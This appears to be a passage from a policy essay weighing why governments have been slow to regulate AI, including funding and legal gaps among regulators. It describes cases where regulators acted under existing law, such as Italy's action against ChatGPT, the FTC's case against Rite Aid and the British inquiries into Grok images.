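Deliberate policy is the best-supported explanation for the US federal government's inaction, because the president and vice president have openly stated that policy more than once. It explains less about Congress, where members of both parties want more safeguards. On the day of the accord, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, called for compulsory testing of frontier models. He also planned a bill to make AI companies liable.

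Industry influence is plausible but harder to establish. Company leaders had lunch with the president and the Speaker on the day the Senate blocked Warner's bill, and Trump praised the "unbelievable growth" he expected from their technology. Schatz doubted that companies heading for record share offerings would put safety before profit. But the industry was divided. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all called for greater government oversight that month, which Trump rejected, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead. A president who wants a strong economy before an election may also side with Nvidia without any lobbying.

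Uncertainty justifies some caution about detailed rules, because a standard written for this year's models could be useless for next year's. Cruz warned Congress not to legislate "hastily". But uncertainty is a poor reason to oppose incident reports, since legislators would learn from them how often models misbehave and how serious the results are. Legislators who hesitate mainly because of uncertainty should be willing to support these reports first, and those who oppose even the reports probably have another motive.

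Some regulators who were willing to act have been short of staff and money. When the British government consulted on its white paper in 2023, the Equality and Human Rights Commission warned that its budget had been frozen at £17.1 million since 2016. The government later offered £10 million to help regulators prepare for AI, which the Commons committee called "clearly insufficient". Regulators have an interest in asking for more money, but inflation does reduce what a frozen budget can pay for.

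Some regulators have the staff but not the legal power. In 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the use of AI in finance. It found that the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises member-owned lenders, could not examine those lenders' technology suppliers, although other banking regulators could examine suppliers to banks. A credit union may therefore trust an AI model from a supplier its regulator cannot examine. The regulator is waiting only for Congress, which the auditors asked in 2015 to grant it this power.

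Diffusion of responsibility is most plausible as an explanation when an official cites someone else's work as the reason for not doing more. Johnson came close to that when he cited the industry's principles, and the EU did so when it cited the late standards. Even in these cases, another motive was present. An interviewer could test the explanation by asking officials what they would do, and by when, if the other party failed to deliver. Officials who are relying on a promise should be able to say what would count as breaking it.

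### What regulators do when the job is clearly theirs

Regulators have acted quickly on AI when an existing law made them responsible for the problem. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in the country. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after giving users more information and more control over their data. European privacy law already gave the authority the power to act, so it did not need an AI law or an agreement with other countries.

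In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission used its general power over unfair business practices against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. It alleged that Rite Aid's facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and the settlement banned the company from using such technology for surveillance for five years. The commission held Rite Aid responsible for failing to check how well the system worked, even though it had bought the technology from others, so companies that know of the case have less reason to leave such checks to their suppliers.

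These cases concern privacy and false accusations, where there were identifiable victims and established law. They are weaker evidence of how a regulator would deal with a model that might help somebody build a weapon, because that harm has not happened and there may be no general law that covers it.

In a British case, the exact limits of a regulator's mandate determined what it could investigate. In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of real people and post them on the social network X. Ofcom opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act within days of the public outcry, and X soon restricted the feature. But in February, Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by Grok's standalone service because of how the Act applied to chatbots. The Information Commissioner's Office, which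 has power over personal data wherever a company uses it, opened an investigation into both X and xAI. The British government then promised to close the gap in the Act.
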